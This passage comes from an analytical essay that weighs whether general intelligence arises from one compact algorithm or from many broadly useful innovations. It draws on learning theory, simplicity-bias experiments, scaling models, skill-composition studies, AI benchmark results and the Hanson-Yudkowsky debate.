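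Social life probably widened the range of tasks our ancestors faced. People in a group may have to guess what a rival believes about a third person, remember who owes what, or plan a deception several steps ahead. Like much of science, these tasks involve hidden states, quantities and long chains of consequences. If our ancestors practised all of this, science looks more like a new combination of familiar tasks than a new domain, and a moderate number of separately evolved abilities might be enough to explain human competence at it.

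However, broad training isn't direct evidence against a compact algorithm. If the same few relations occur in almost every problem, a single mechanism for handling them would have been useful almost everywhere. Koenigshofer instead concludes that general intelligence emerges from a collection of specialisations, but the recurrence of those relations is consistent with either view. Writing a formal proof is still some distance from the training tasks, since no ancestor had to do it.

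### Uneven results

If a learner relied mainly on one algorithm for every task, its success should roughly follow how hard each task is and how much information the task provides. The strongest models of 2026 perform unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how coding agents, models that carry out programming work by themselves, perform on the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise isn't a clean measure of ability.

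Length alone doesn't seem to explain the agents' failures. If they had a constant chance of going wrong in each hour, doubling the length of a task would have cut their success rate from 46% to about 21% (0.46 squared), well below the actual 35%. The type of task appears to matter more. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. This is weak evidence against a compact algorithm, because the second job may be harder. Comparing the agents' success on pairs of tasks that people with the same background find equally hard would give stronger evidence.

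Elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, provide an example from mathematics. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts the search for curves of high rank. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Anthropic's model Claude had beaten the record in days. By November, searchers had used AI to help search roughly 10¹⁹ curves and had found three of rank at least 32.

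All the new curves came from the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which slices a particular geometric surface to find promising curves. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has since found several other surfaces that work about as well. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. The mathematicians quoted in Quanta Magazine think answering that question requires a new idea, and they saw no sign that any human or computer had it.

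AI has therefore carried a known method much further, which is closer to handling a larger instance than to entering a new domain. Its failure to find the missing idea is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem, because people have been missing the idea for longer. The failure also doesn't show that AI lacks ideas in general, since Alpöge also worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Faisal notes.

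### What failures reveal

A failure can rule out some hypotheses about what is inside a learner, while a success is often compatible with all of them. The network that mistook a leopard-print sofa for a leopard had passed thousands of tests on real leopards, none of which showed that it might be relying on the spots. Yudkowsky's rough test for shallow patterns applies the same principle by looking for failures just outside the data. The test is most informative when the new case requires only abilities the system has already shown.

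How accuracy falls as problems get longer is also evidence of what a learner has learned. Suppose a learner trained on sums of up to 16 digits knows column addition but gets one digit in a thousand wrong. It will get about 98% of 16-digit sums right, 97% of 32-digit sums and 37% of 1,000-digit sums. A learner whose accuracy collapses at 17 digits is doing something else. A stock of patterns tied to the training range would produce that kind of collapse. Wei's standard, that any accuracy below 100% proves a model hasn't learned the rule at all, is too strict, because even accountants make occasional mistakes in addition.

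Across domains, a compact algorithm should fail mostly where problems are hard or information is missing. A collection of innovations should instead fail on clusters of tasks that need the same missing ability. For example, if it lacked a good way of tracking positions in space, it would do badly at chess, furniture assembly and molecular geometry, but well at equally hard tasks that don't require spatial tracking.

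Some failures have little to do with the learned mechanism. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. No leading model had got past the first level of one of the games with the official harness. When OpenAI used a harness that retained the model's reasoning between moves, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. The earlier result was due to a harness setting and didn't show that the model had learned only shallow patterns.

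Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to its weights. The same harness worked on nearly all of the games, which suggests that the failures had a common cause rather than a separate missing skill for each game, and that the model already had most of the abilities the games require. But the harness also supplied a general method for investigating an unknown game, so that part of the competence came from its designers.

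## Whether blind search favours simple solutions that extrapolate

According to premise 4, a search without foresight would find a general mechanism only if the mechanism were simple. Whether a general rule is the simplest solution depends on how many cases the learner has to get right. Suppose the rule takes 200 bits to describe, and memorising one case takes 10 bits. The rule is then shorter only if there are more than 20 cases. With 1,000 cases, memorising takes 10,000 bits and the rule still takes 200.

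A search biased towards short descriptions would therefore move from memorising to using the rule as the learner's experience grew. This supports the compact-mechanism view only if real searches have this bias and the short solutions they find also work outside the training distribution. The evidence for the bias is fairly good, but short solutions often fail outside the training range.

### What simplicity guarantees

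A standard result in learning theory, the Occam bound, links simplicity to success on new samples. Let K be the description length of the learner's rule in bits, and n the number of training samples, all drawn independently from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

True error is the share of mistakes on new samples from the same distribution. With K = 200, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.084. If a 200-bit rule gets 1% of its training samples wrong, we can be 95% confident that it will get at most 9.4% of new ones wrong. A list of all 10,000 samples would take 100,000 bits, which makes the added term greater than 1 and the bound useless.

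The bound works because there are few short rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter version for rules that make no mistakes in training, with an error of at most (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n, or about 1.4% with the same numbers. At most 2²⁰⁰ rules, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, have descriptions of up to 200 bits. A rule with a true error above 1.4% has a chance of at most about 3 in 10⁶² of getting all 10,000 samples right. Even if all of those rules were that bad, the chance that any of them would get every sample right is only about 5%.

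The bound assumes that new samples come from the training distribution, so it covers only the mildest kind of novelty. It also lets us infer generalisation from simplicity, but success on new samples doesn't prove that a rule is short. A field guide with a separate entry for each of 5,000 species has a very long description, yet birdwatchers use it to identify individual birds that its authors never saw.

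### No free lunch

A search also can't generalise without some bias in which solutions it tries or prefers. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One of them, the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, returns 9 for 0. Averaged over all the functions that fit, every learner does no better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

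The same is true of natural selection. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of these functions, chosen at random from all of them. Every day, all the creatures receive the same number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number. After three days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the number on the fourth day is new, only one in 19 of them survives, the same fraction as if there had been no earlier selection.

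A learner also can't get the missing bias by noting which kinds of function turned up in earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to the series of problems. Any set of past problems is compatible with every possible next one.

So trial and error alone doesn't explain why a learner succeeds on new tasks, because that success must also depend on which solutions the search was likely to produce before it scored any of them.

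### Evidence for a simplicity bias

Neural networks have a bias towards simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible settings, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. The probability of getting a function roughly halved with each extra bit in its description length, which they estimated with a compression method.

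They then trained networks on 64 of the settings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. The trained networks did far better when the target function was simple. They also arrived at each function about as often as expected from how often random weights produced it, so the bias towards simple functions was mostly there before training began.

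To check that this bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by starting networks from more widely scattered weights. These networks generalised much worse on simple targets, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That advantage was too small because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the probability of each function must at least halve per bit to stop complex functions from together being more likely than simple ones. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

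This is good evidence that simplicity bias helps networks generalise, because the researchers varied the bias and watched performance change. But all their test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which training itself introduces.

Evolution has a similar bias towards simplicity. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains it with monkeys typing at random. A monkey has to hit 1,000 correct keys to type "01" 500 times. If a computer runs what the monkey types as code, 21 correct keys are enough to print the same string, so the string is far more likely to appear by chance. Genes are more like the code than the string, because development uses them to build a body.

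In one simulation, square tiles assembled themselves into shapes according to instructions in a genome. Selection favoured 16-tile shapes but treated all 13 million of them equally. The 17 most symmetrical shapes still made up about 30% of the outcomes. Real protein complexes and RNA molecules also tend towards simple forms. In a model of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast, the natural pattern of activity was both the simplest found and the most likely to arise by random mutation.

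These results are about molecules and a gene network, not behaviour. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends them to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed as a simple model of how bodies develop, but says that evidence from real development will be harder to obtain. These studies don't show how strong the bias is for mechanisms of thought.

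Even a strong simplicity bias may not lead a search to the general rule. Suppose mutations set bits at random. A particular 10-bit entry turns up about once in 1,000 tries, and selection can keep it because it helps immediately. Collecting 20 such entries takes roughly 20,000 tries, whereas producing a particular 200-bit rule all at once takes about 10⁶⁰. The two solutions are equally long, but the search is very unlikely to find the rule unless parts of it are useful before the whole is complete. These numbers don't apply to networks, because gradient descent doesn't guess bits at random, but it too moves only in directions that improve the current score.

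Selection may not favour the simplest available solution. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, simulated a population of functions that turn environmental cues, such as temperature, into traits. They grouped the functions by complexity, measured as the number of adjustable parameters. In a typical generation, the fittest individual belonged to the most complex group, but it often lost its lead by the next generation because it had succeeded by fitting passing details of the environment. Simple groups led only at the start, and the group that eventually took over was the one whose complexity matched the environment's, even though the simulation did not penalise complexity.

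This model predicts a complicated mechanism if our ancestors' world was complicated. But the simulation included every function from the start, so it doesn't show that a blind search could have found the complicated ones. Rappeport and Nitzan also found that environments that change often favour simpler functions, which gives premise 4 some support.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, found that conditions that reduce overfitting (fitting accidental details of the training data) in machine learning also help natural selection produce forms of development that suit new environments. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, links generalisation to having more parameters. As engineers enlarge a network, its error on new data typically falls, rises to a peak when the network has just enough parameters to fit its training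 data exactly, and then falls again. Frank predicts a similar pattern in living things, with yeast generalising more than bacteria and multicellular organisms more than yeast, but presents no new data to support this.

Frank's proposal conflicts with the compact-mechanism view less than it seems to. Frank also holds that large systems tend to settle on simple, smooth solutions, because those take up more of the space of possible parameter settings. So a network with billions of weights could compute a function with a short description. But Frank's account of evolution is closer to the many-innovations view, because it describes lineages as accumulating broad solutions rather than converging on a single one.

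### Simple rules that fail elsewhere

When training covers only a few cases, the shortest rule that fits them may be a list. Yang and colleagues describe a learner that should accept a string of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and reject everything else. Among all strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" gets all of these strings right, but it wrongly rejects 000111. With the made-up figures from earlier, the list takes 20 bits and the real rule takes 200. The real rule would be shorter only once training included strings of 42 digits.

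Shortcuts can also persist through much more training than this. Yang and colleagues trained small language models on nested arithmetic, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1. One model could see all its earlier working. A second, which they call recursive, solved each subproblem without seeing the earlier working and passed back only the answer. On problems whose working was no longer than in training, both scored at least 99.6%. When the working was 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the first model fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model scored 99.3%. Beyond five times the limit, the first model scored 9.7% and the recursive model 76.4%. Every answer was a single digit, so guessing would have scored about 10%.

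Their explanation is that the full record offers shortcuts. For example, a number written elsewhere in the record might happen to equal the answer throughout training, and copying it is simpler than doing the calculation. They prove that if a model's rule is shorter than any rule that uses only the subproblem, the model must get some familiar subproblem wrong when the surrounding text changes. A bias towards short rules would not have been enough to prevent such errors. The recursive model avoided them because its designers had hidden the irrelevant text, much as Wei's design helped a network add million-digit numbers.

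In other cases, the right rule and the wrong one have almost the same description length. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. It might have learned the intended rule, or it might have learned to answer correctly when that pixel is red and swap the two labels when it is yellow. Both rules fit the photographs equally well, and a network can represent them almost equally easily. Nobody expects a real network to swap cats and dogs because of one yellow pixel, but the classic theorems of learning theory can't explain why it wouldn't.

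Aaronson and colleagues propose preferring sparse rules, which depend on as few features of the input as possible. This favours the intended rule because it ignores the pixel. They prove that a sparse rule that fits enough training samples will also work on a new distribution, as long as the new distribution matches the old one on every feature that either the learned rule or the true rule uses. The other features can change in any way. The number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so searching through many irrelevant features requires few extra samples.

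That condition excludes some of the most important failures. "Anything with these spots is a leopard" is a very sparse rule. In the training photographs, a leopard's spots and shape always appeared together, but the leopard-print sofa had the spots without the shape. Because the combination of features had changed, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule will classify the sofa correctly.

More data from the same range may not help either. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares the sine wave with a polynomial that imitates it. Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than about 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. The researchers trained a network on the sine wave between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 156% of the average size of the correct values. A network with the same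 design that received sin x and cos x as inputs, instead of x, fitted the training range equally well but had an error of only 0.3% on the test. Those inputs nearly supply the answer, so the knowledge that the wave repeats came from the researchers.

They also prove a limit on how well anyone can choose between two such candidates using noisy data. Let ε be the typical gap between the candidates within the training range, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and n the number of samples. No method can guarantee picking the true candidate with a probability above Φ(√n × ε ÷ 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and n = 100, the limit is 52%, barely better than chance. A million samples would be enough to tell these two candidates apart almost every time. But however small a gap we choose, infinitely many other candidates differ by less than that within the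 training range and still diverge outside it.

A bias can help a learner extrapolate only if it suits the domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, accept that training may steer networks towards smooth functions, but argue that this doesn't explain why smooth functions work. They attribute this success to a matching structure in photographs, where brightness changes gradually across most objects and abruptly at their edges. Networks may learn badly from data without such structure.

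*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. It argues that nature took millions of years to solve the problems that machine learning now tackles, so a trivial solution probably relies on some superficial feature of the training data. This is sensible advice about a rule that has passed tests only on familiar kinds of data. It applies less to a rule that also works in very different domains, and the argument for a compact algorithm starts from that kind of success.

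### The defence from universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues think universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a general answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. A universal predictor combines the forecasts of all possible programs, as AIXI does, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of its length.

Unlike the Occam bound, the universal predictor's guarantee doesn't require the future to come from the same distribution as the past. The penalty for each forecast, in bits, is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the probability it gave to what happened, so a probability of one half has a penalty of one bit. If a 200-bit program forecasts a sequence well, the predictor's total penalty exceeds the program's by at most about 200 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million forecasts, that averages at most about 0.0002 bits each. The predictor can still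 be badly wrong just after conditions change, but it can't keep incurring large penalties that the program would have avoided.

How strongly this supports trusting simplicity depends on what counts as simple. In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a puzzle about the invented colour "grue", which Aaronson and colleagues define as green until January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined fits "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well. If the date adds 30 bits, universal induction favours green by about a billion to one. But people whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", meaning blue until 2030 and green afterwards, would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards". To them, green would seem the more complicated idea.

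Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, meaning how short a description is for someone who already has certain information. "The text of *Hamlet*" is a complete description for someone who owns a copy, but not for someone who has never heard of the play. They prove that a predictor can substantially outperform universal induction only if it contains additional information about the data.

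Like AIXI, universal induction isn't computable, and the evidence that leading AI systems approximate it is preliminary. Philosophers including Tom Sterkenburg dispute that it is the ideal. Even if it explains why learners generalise, those learners may not be compact. An engineer can download and run an enormous language model with one short command, which makes the model highly accessible despite its size.

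### Whether compression favours learned search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued that a simplicity bias would select learned search, a general mechanism that runs inside the learner, unlike the outer search that produces it. A learned search takes a goal, considers possible plans and returns one that should achieve the goal. If training is varied, a procedure for finding good responses can stay short even as a list of them becomes very long.

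Suppose a learner has to find routes between any two of 100 towns. There are 4,950 pairs, so a complete list at 50 bits per route takes 247,500 bits. A map with 300 roads at 20 bits each takes 6,000 bits, and a path-finding procedure might take another 2,000. Together, the map and the procedure are about 3% as long as the list.

A path-finding procedure can also break up a long journey by finding a route to a town halfway, then a route from there to the destination. To do this, it must accept any start and destination, so it can't have one goal built in. It can even generate some of its own heuristics by temporarily ignoring constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps it choose the next passage to try.

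Search takes time, however. Hubinger and colleagues recognised that a penalty on running time would favour stored answers over search, even when the stored answers take up more space. A network that must respond after a fixed number of steps can do only a little searching. This objection is weaker for today's leading models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Critics also doubt that training favours short programs. Many engineers use a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, but small weights aren't the same as a short description. The two may still be related. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a result by Arthur Jacot that, under certain assumptions, links one measure of the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody has established whether ordinary training minimises that measure.

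Even if the compression argument is right, it doesn't show that the learner's competence comes mostly from the search procedure. In the towns example, three quarters of the shorter solution is the map. A learner that also had to diagnose illnesses and repair engines would need a large body of knowledge about each, and perhaps separate heuristics for using it. The argument also requires enough variety in training. If the learner had to handle only 20 of the routes, it could store them in 1,000 bits, which is less than the map and the search procedure take up together.

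## Many broadly useful innovations as a rival explanation

Premise 3 requires a mechanism that doesn't depend on the details of the training tasks. Many separate innovations could meet that condition as well as one algorithm could, but only if enough of them are useful for more than one thing. Counting, for example, helps with trade, music and astronomy, and working backwards from a goal helps with almost any plan. A beaver's instinct for building dams helps only with dams, and a learner with thousands of such instincts would still fail at most new tasks.

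### Hanson's case

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Their main question was whether one AI project could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. The answer depends partly on whether intelligence comes from a few powerful insights or many small ones.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so quickly that it plans to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson thought this happened because a few key insights are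 rarely enough to make a tool effective. A tool also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the important difference between Engelbart's team and the human brain was how directly each one's output fed back into its own ability to improve.

After a live debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson summed up his position in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He gave five reasons to think that powerful insights into the architecture of thought are rare. He used "architecture" to mean how a mind is organised and "content" to mean what it knows.

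Research on innovation in general gives one reason to favor many innovations over a single insight. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and the few innovations that are useful over a wide range usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so a single insight that improved all of it would be very unusual. Human history gives another reason. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately increase the number of people the land could support, but it made that number grow faster. Farming and industry had the same effect. Hanson inferred that all three mainly helped innovations spread, so any change to the brain's architecture must have done so too.

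The other three reasons come from the history of AI. Veteran researchers told Hanson's generation that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Doug Lenat concluded from building Eurisko, the program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, that the main obstacle was a lack of content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. And most successes in AI came when cheaper hardware let people run old methods at larger scale. Hanson also credited recent successes, such as the quiz-playing program Watson, to the integration of many small contributions.

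Language models have since partly borne out Hanson's prediction that the broad abilities of future AI would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", which fairly describes a network trained on an enormous amount of text. But Lenat's next system, Cyc, had a great deal of content and still did not learn fast, as Hanson acknowledged. Language models absorbed far more content with one simple training method, and Hanson seems to have underestimated how much a single method could take in.

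Yudkowsky had offered six reasons on the other side, including that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, that humans dominate chimpanzees, and that science brought progress to many fields at once. Hanson had an alternative explanation for each. Something like brain chemistry could affect every task, culture could account for the lead over chimpanzees, and science could have needed only enough people in contact with one another. These alternatives show that the evidence doesn't require a special architecture, though the brain may still have one.

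### From shallow heuristics to deep ones

The rival explanation also doesn't require every heuristic to be crude. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Yudkowsky's view that plans with a large effect on the world require forecasting, noticing obstacles and finding ways around them, which a long list of shallow heuristics probably can't do. Shah agreed that such plans need this kind of reasoning, but he expected heuristics to become "less and less shallow" until they produced it. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

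Rules for finding a route show how this might happen. "Turn left at the church" works in one village, and "follow the river" works in one valley. "Head towards the destination and go round anything in the way" works in most places, but fails at a dead end. A traveller who adds "if stuck, go back to the last junction and try another road" has something close to a general search procedure. Each rule works in more places than the one before, which fits Shah's picture. Yudkowsky could reply that the last addition is just the kind of sharp change he means. With it, a traveller who remembers which roads they have tried will eventually reach any place the roads lead to.

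In 2024 some researchers discussed a stronger claim, the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis. It holds that everything a neural network does comes from simple functions, such as looking up a fact or comparing two numbers, some of which use the outputs of others. One objection is that any computation fits this description. Column addition consists of looking up single-digit sums and carrying, and a computer's processor consists of simple logic gates. A network could therefore be a bag of heuristics and still contain a compact general algorithm made from those heuristics.

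Defenders of the hypothesis accept that it explains too much as it stands. They suggest that its testable part is the claim that people could understand a network once they had broken it down into heuristics. But understanding each part doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. Nobody can understand a processor by looking at its logic gates one at a time, though each gate is easy to understand. A critic proposed making the hypothesis more precise by adding limits, for example that a network uses each heuristic in fewer than five different ways. Such a limit would exclude a compact general algorithm, whose parts would be used in almost every domain. It would also exclude counting, leaving only the weaker kind of rival.

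Shift ciphers can help distinguish a specialised trick from a general procedure. They move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, and by far the most common shift is 13. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 was unusually good at decoding shifts of 13, as it would be if it had a heuristic just for them. But it also did better on shifts that took fewer steps to undo, which suggests that it was moving letters step by step and sometimes making mistakes. Someone who favours the bag of heuristics can answer that a rule for moving a letter one place, plus a limited ability to repeat it, would produce the same results. That may be right, but a rule that a model can repeat to undo any shift is already most of a compact algorithm for shift ciphers.

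### Learning skills one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the many-innovations view a mathematical form. It proposes that networks acquire knowledge and skills in indivisible pieces, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. Suppose the k-th piece is useful on a share of examples proportional to 1 ÷ k^(1+α). A network that has learned the first n pieces has an avoidable error roughly proportional to 1 ÷ n^α. The error falls smoothly as n grows, even though each piece is either present or absent.

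They tested this on small networks with 500 tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 had an odd or even sum. Some tasks came up much more often than others. The networks learned each task abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly.

The evidence from language is weaker. In the Pythia family of language models, error fell with size at a rate that implies an α of about 0.083. With an α this small, rare skills matter a lot, because a model needs about 4,200 times as many pieces (2 to the power 1 ÷ 0.083) to halve its avoidable error. Michaud and colleagues also took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same weights. In one group, the predictions continued a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about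 1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, where the theory predicted 1.08. As the models grew, their predictions of most words improved at several sizes instead of all at once. This could mean that several pieces contribute to each prediction, or that learning isn't made up of discrete pieces. Michaud and colleagues said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption.

If the model is even roughly right, it counts against premise 4, that a search without foresight finds only simple mechanisms. Gradient descent can add these pieces one at a time, because each one reduces the error by itself. A network could become competent at a great many things this way, and the full set of pieces could be enormous.

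Later work examines how the pieces depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the original model with a "Domino" model of the order in which skills arrive. The Domino model predicts a different rate of improvement over training. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that the order depends on how often a piece is useful, divided by how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. For example, raising a number to the eighth power is hard to learn directly, but easy for a network that can already square numbers, which only has to square three times.

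Minniti and colleagues also found that, for the same set of tasks, how often each task appears in training can determine whether a network learns widely useful innovations or single-use ones. They gave small networks simple tasks and composite tasks that could build on the answers to the simple ones. When both kinds appeared about equally often, the networks learned the simple tasks first. When the composite tasks appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of those first, and their errors looked more like those of a learner taking a shortcut.

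*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded when real language models with up to 13 billion weights learned each of 91 simple tasks. The order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, even when the training text differed. The models learned copying early, then changes such as turning text into capitals, then translation, with multi-step arithmetic among the last. In 54 of 76 comparisons, they learned a composite task no earlier than the tasks it was built from. In three cases they learned it before both of its parts, so they can't always have learned composite tasks by joining the parts.

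### Combining skills

A learner's stock of skills can cover tasks outside its training only if the learner can combine those skills in new ways. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argued that this ability arises almost automatically as models grow. They assumed that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that a model's mistakes on simple questions about the text rise and fall with its avoidable error in predicting text.

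Their argument starts by joining texts in pairs. A pair contains twice as many mistakes as a single text, but it also uses twice as many skills, so we can treat it as one text that draws on pairs of skills. If a larger model makes half as many mistakes, its error rate on the joined texts equals the smaller model's rate on single texts, so its guaranteed competence on pairs of skills is as high as the smaller model's on single skills. Under the scaling trend they use, making the model and its training text ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable error. Another tenfold increase brings sets of four skills to the same level.

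With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for any training text to include. A model that could handle even a tenth of them would have to combine skills in ways its training text didn't. But this wouldn't show competence in new domains, because Arora and Goyal measure competence on texts from the training distribution and note that their measure doesn't cover what happens when that distribution changes.

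In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues tested the idea by asking chatbots to write text that combined randomly chosen skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, and the researchers calculated that many of those combinations were probably not in its training data. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) cites several other studies that found models combining skills in ways that went beyond their training.

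Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can also extend a skill to longer problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports on small models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training puzzles had only three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion weights then solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and about 40% of six-number puzzles.

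Other results show that combining skills isn't automatic. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open models examples of simple tasks in the prompt, then asked for a task that combined them. The examples sometimes made performance worse because the models had trouble recognising which skills they needed and putting them together, even when other examples spelled out the steps. These models often couldn't reliably combine skills they had, or had at least just seen demonstrated.

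### How much can a stock of innovations cover?

An example with made-up numbers shows why it matters how widely useful the innovations are. Suppose there are 1,000 possible innovations, each task requires five, and training covers 100 tasks. Suppose also that the learner acquires every innovation the training tasks require and can combine them freely.

If all the innovations are equally useful, each of the 500 draws in training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a given one. The chance of picking it at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.394. A new task needs five innovations, so the learner has all five for only about 0.9% of new tasks (0.394⁵).

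Now suppose that 50 of the innovations account for 90% of all uses, with the number of innovations and the amount of training unchanged. The learner almost certainly acquires all 50, plus about 5% of the other 950. The chance that it has any one innovation a new task needs is then about 0.905, so it has every innovation it needs for about 61% of new tasks (0.905⁵).

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 on a compact mechanism and thinks it would have an 80% chance of handling a new task. They then watch the learner succeed at one new task chosen at random. If the only alternative is the equally useful innovations, the odds become 0.25 × 0.8 ÷ 0.0095, or about 21 to 1 in favour of the compact mechanism. If the only alternative is the concentrated stock, the odds become about 1 to 3, so the probability of a compact mechanism rises only from 20% to 25%.

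The exponent that Michaud and colleagues estimated for language falls between these cases. If the usefulness of the 1,000 innovations declined at that rate, the top 50 would account for about 67% of uses.

| How uses are spread over the 1,000 innovations | New tasks fully covered | Odds on a compact mechanism after one success |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.9% | 21 to 1 |
| At the rate estimated for language | 24% | slightly below even |
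| 50 innovations supply 90% | 61% | 1 to 3 |

Nobody has measured this spread for human abilities, and next-word prediction may not be a good guide to it. Hanson's own evidence also makes the concentrated stock look less likely, since he argued that most value comes from small innovations and that widely useful ones are rare. He can still argue that a few dozen widely useful innovations would be enough.

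More evidence could distinguish the compact mechanism from the concentrated stock. Each further success multiplies the odds in favor of the compact mechanism by about 1.3 (0.8 ÷ 0.61), and each failure roughly halves them (0.2 ÷ 0.39). Ten successes would raise the odds from 1:4 to about 4:1, whereas seven successes and three failures would leave them almost unchanged. Supporting the compact mechanism therefore requires consistent success across randomly chosen tasks, not just a list of impressive successes in different fields.

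Broader training makes even the narrower innovations a serious rival explanation. After 1,000 training tasks instead of 100, a learner with equally useful innovations would have every innovation it needs for about 97% of new tasks. With the concentrated stock, the figure would be about 74%, because many of the rarer innovations would still not have come up in training.

### When a few innovations amount to a core

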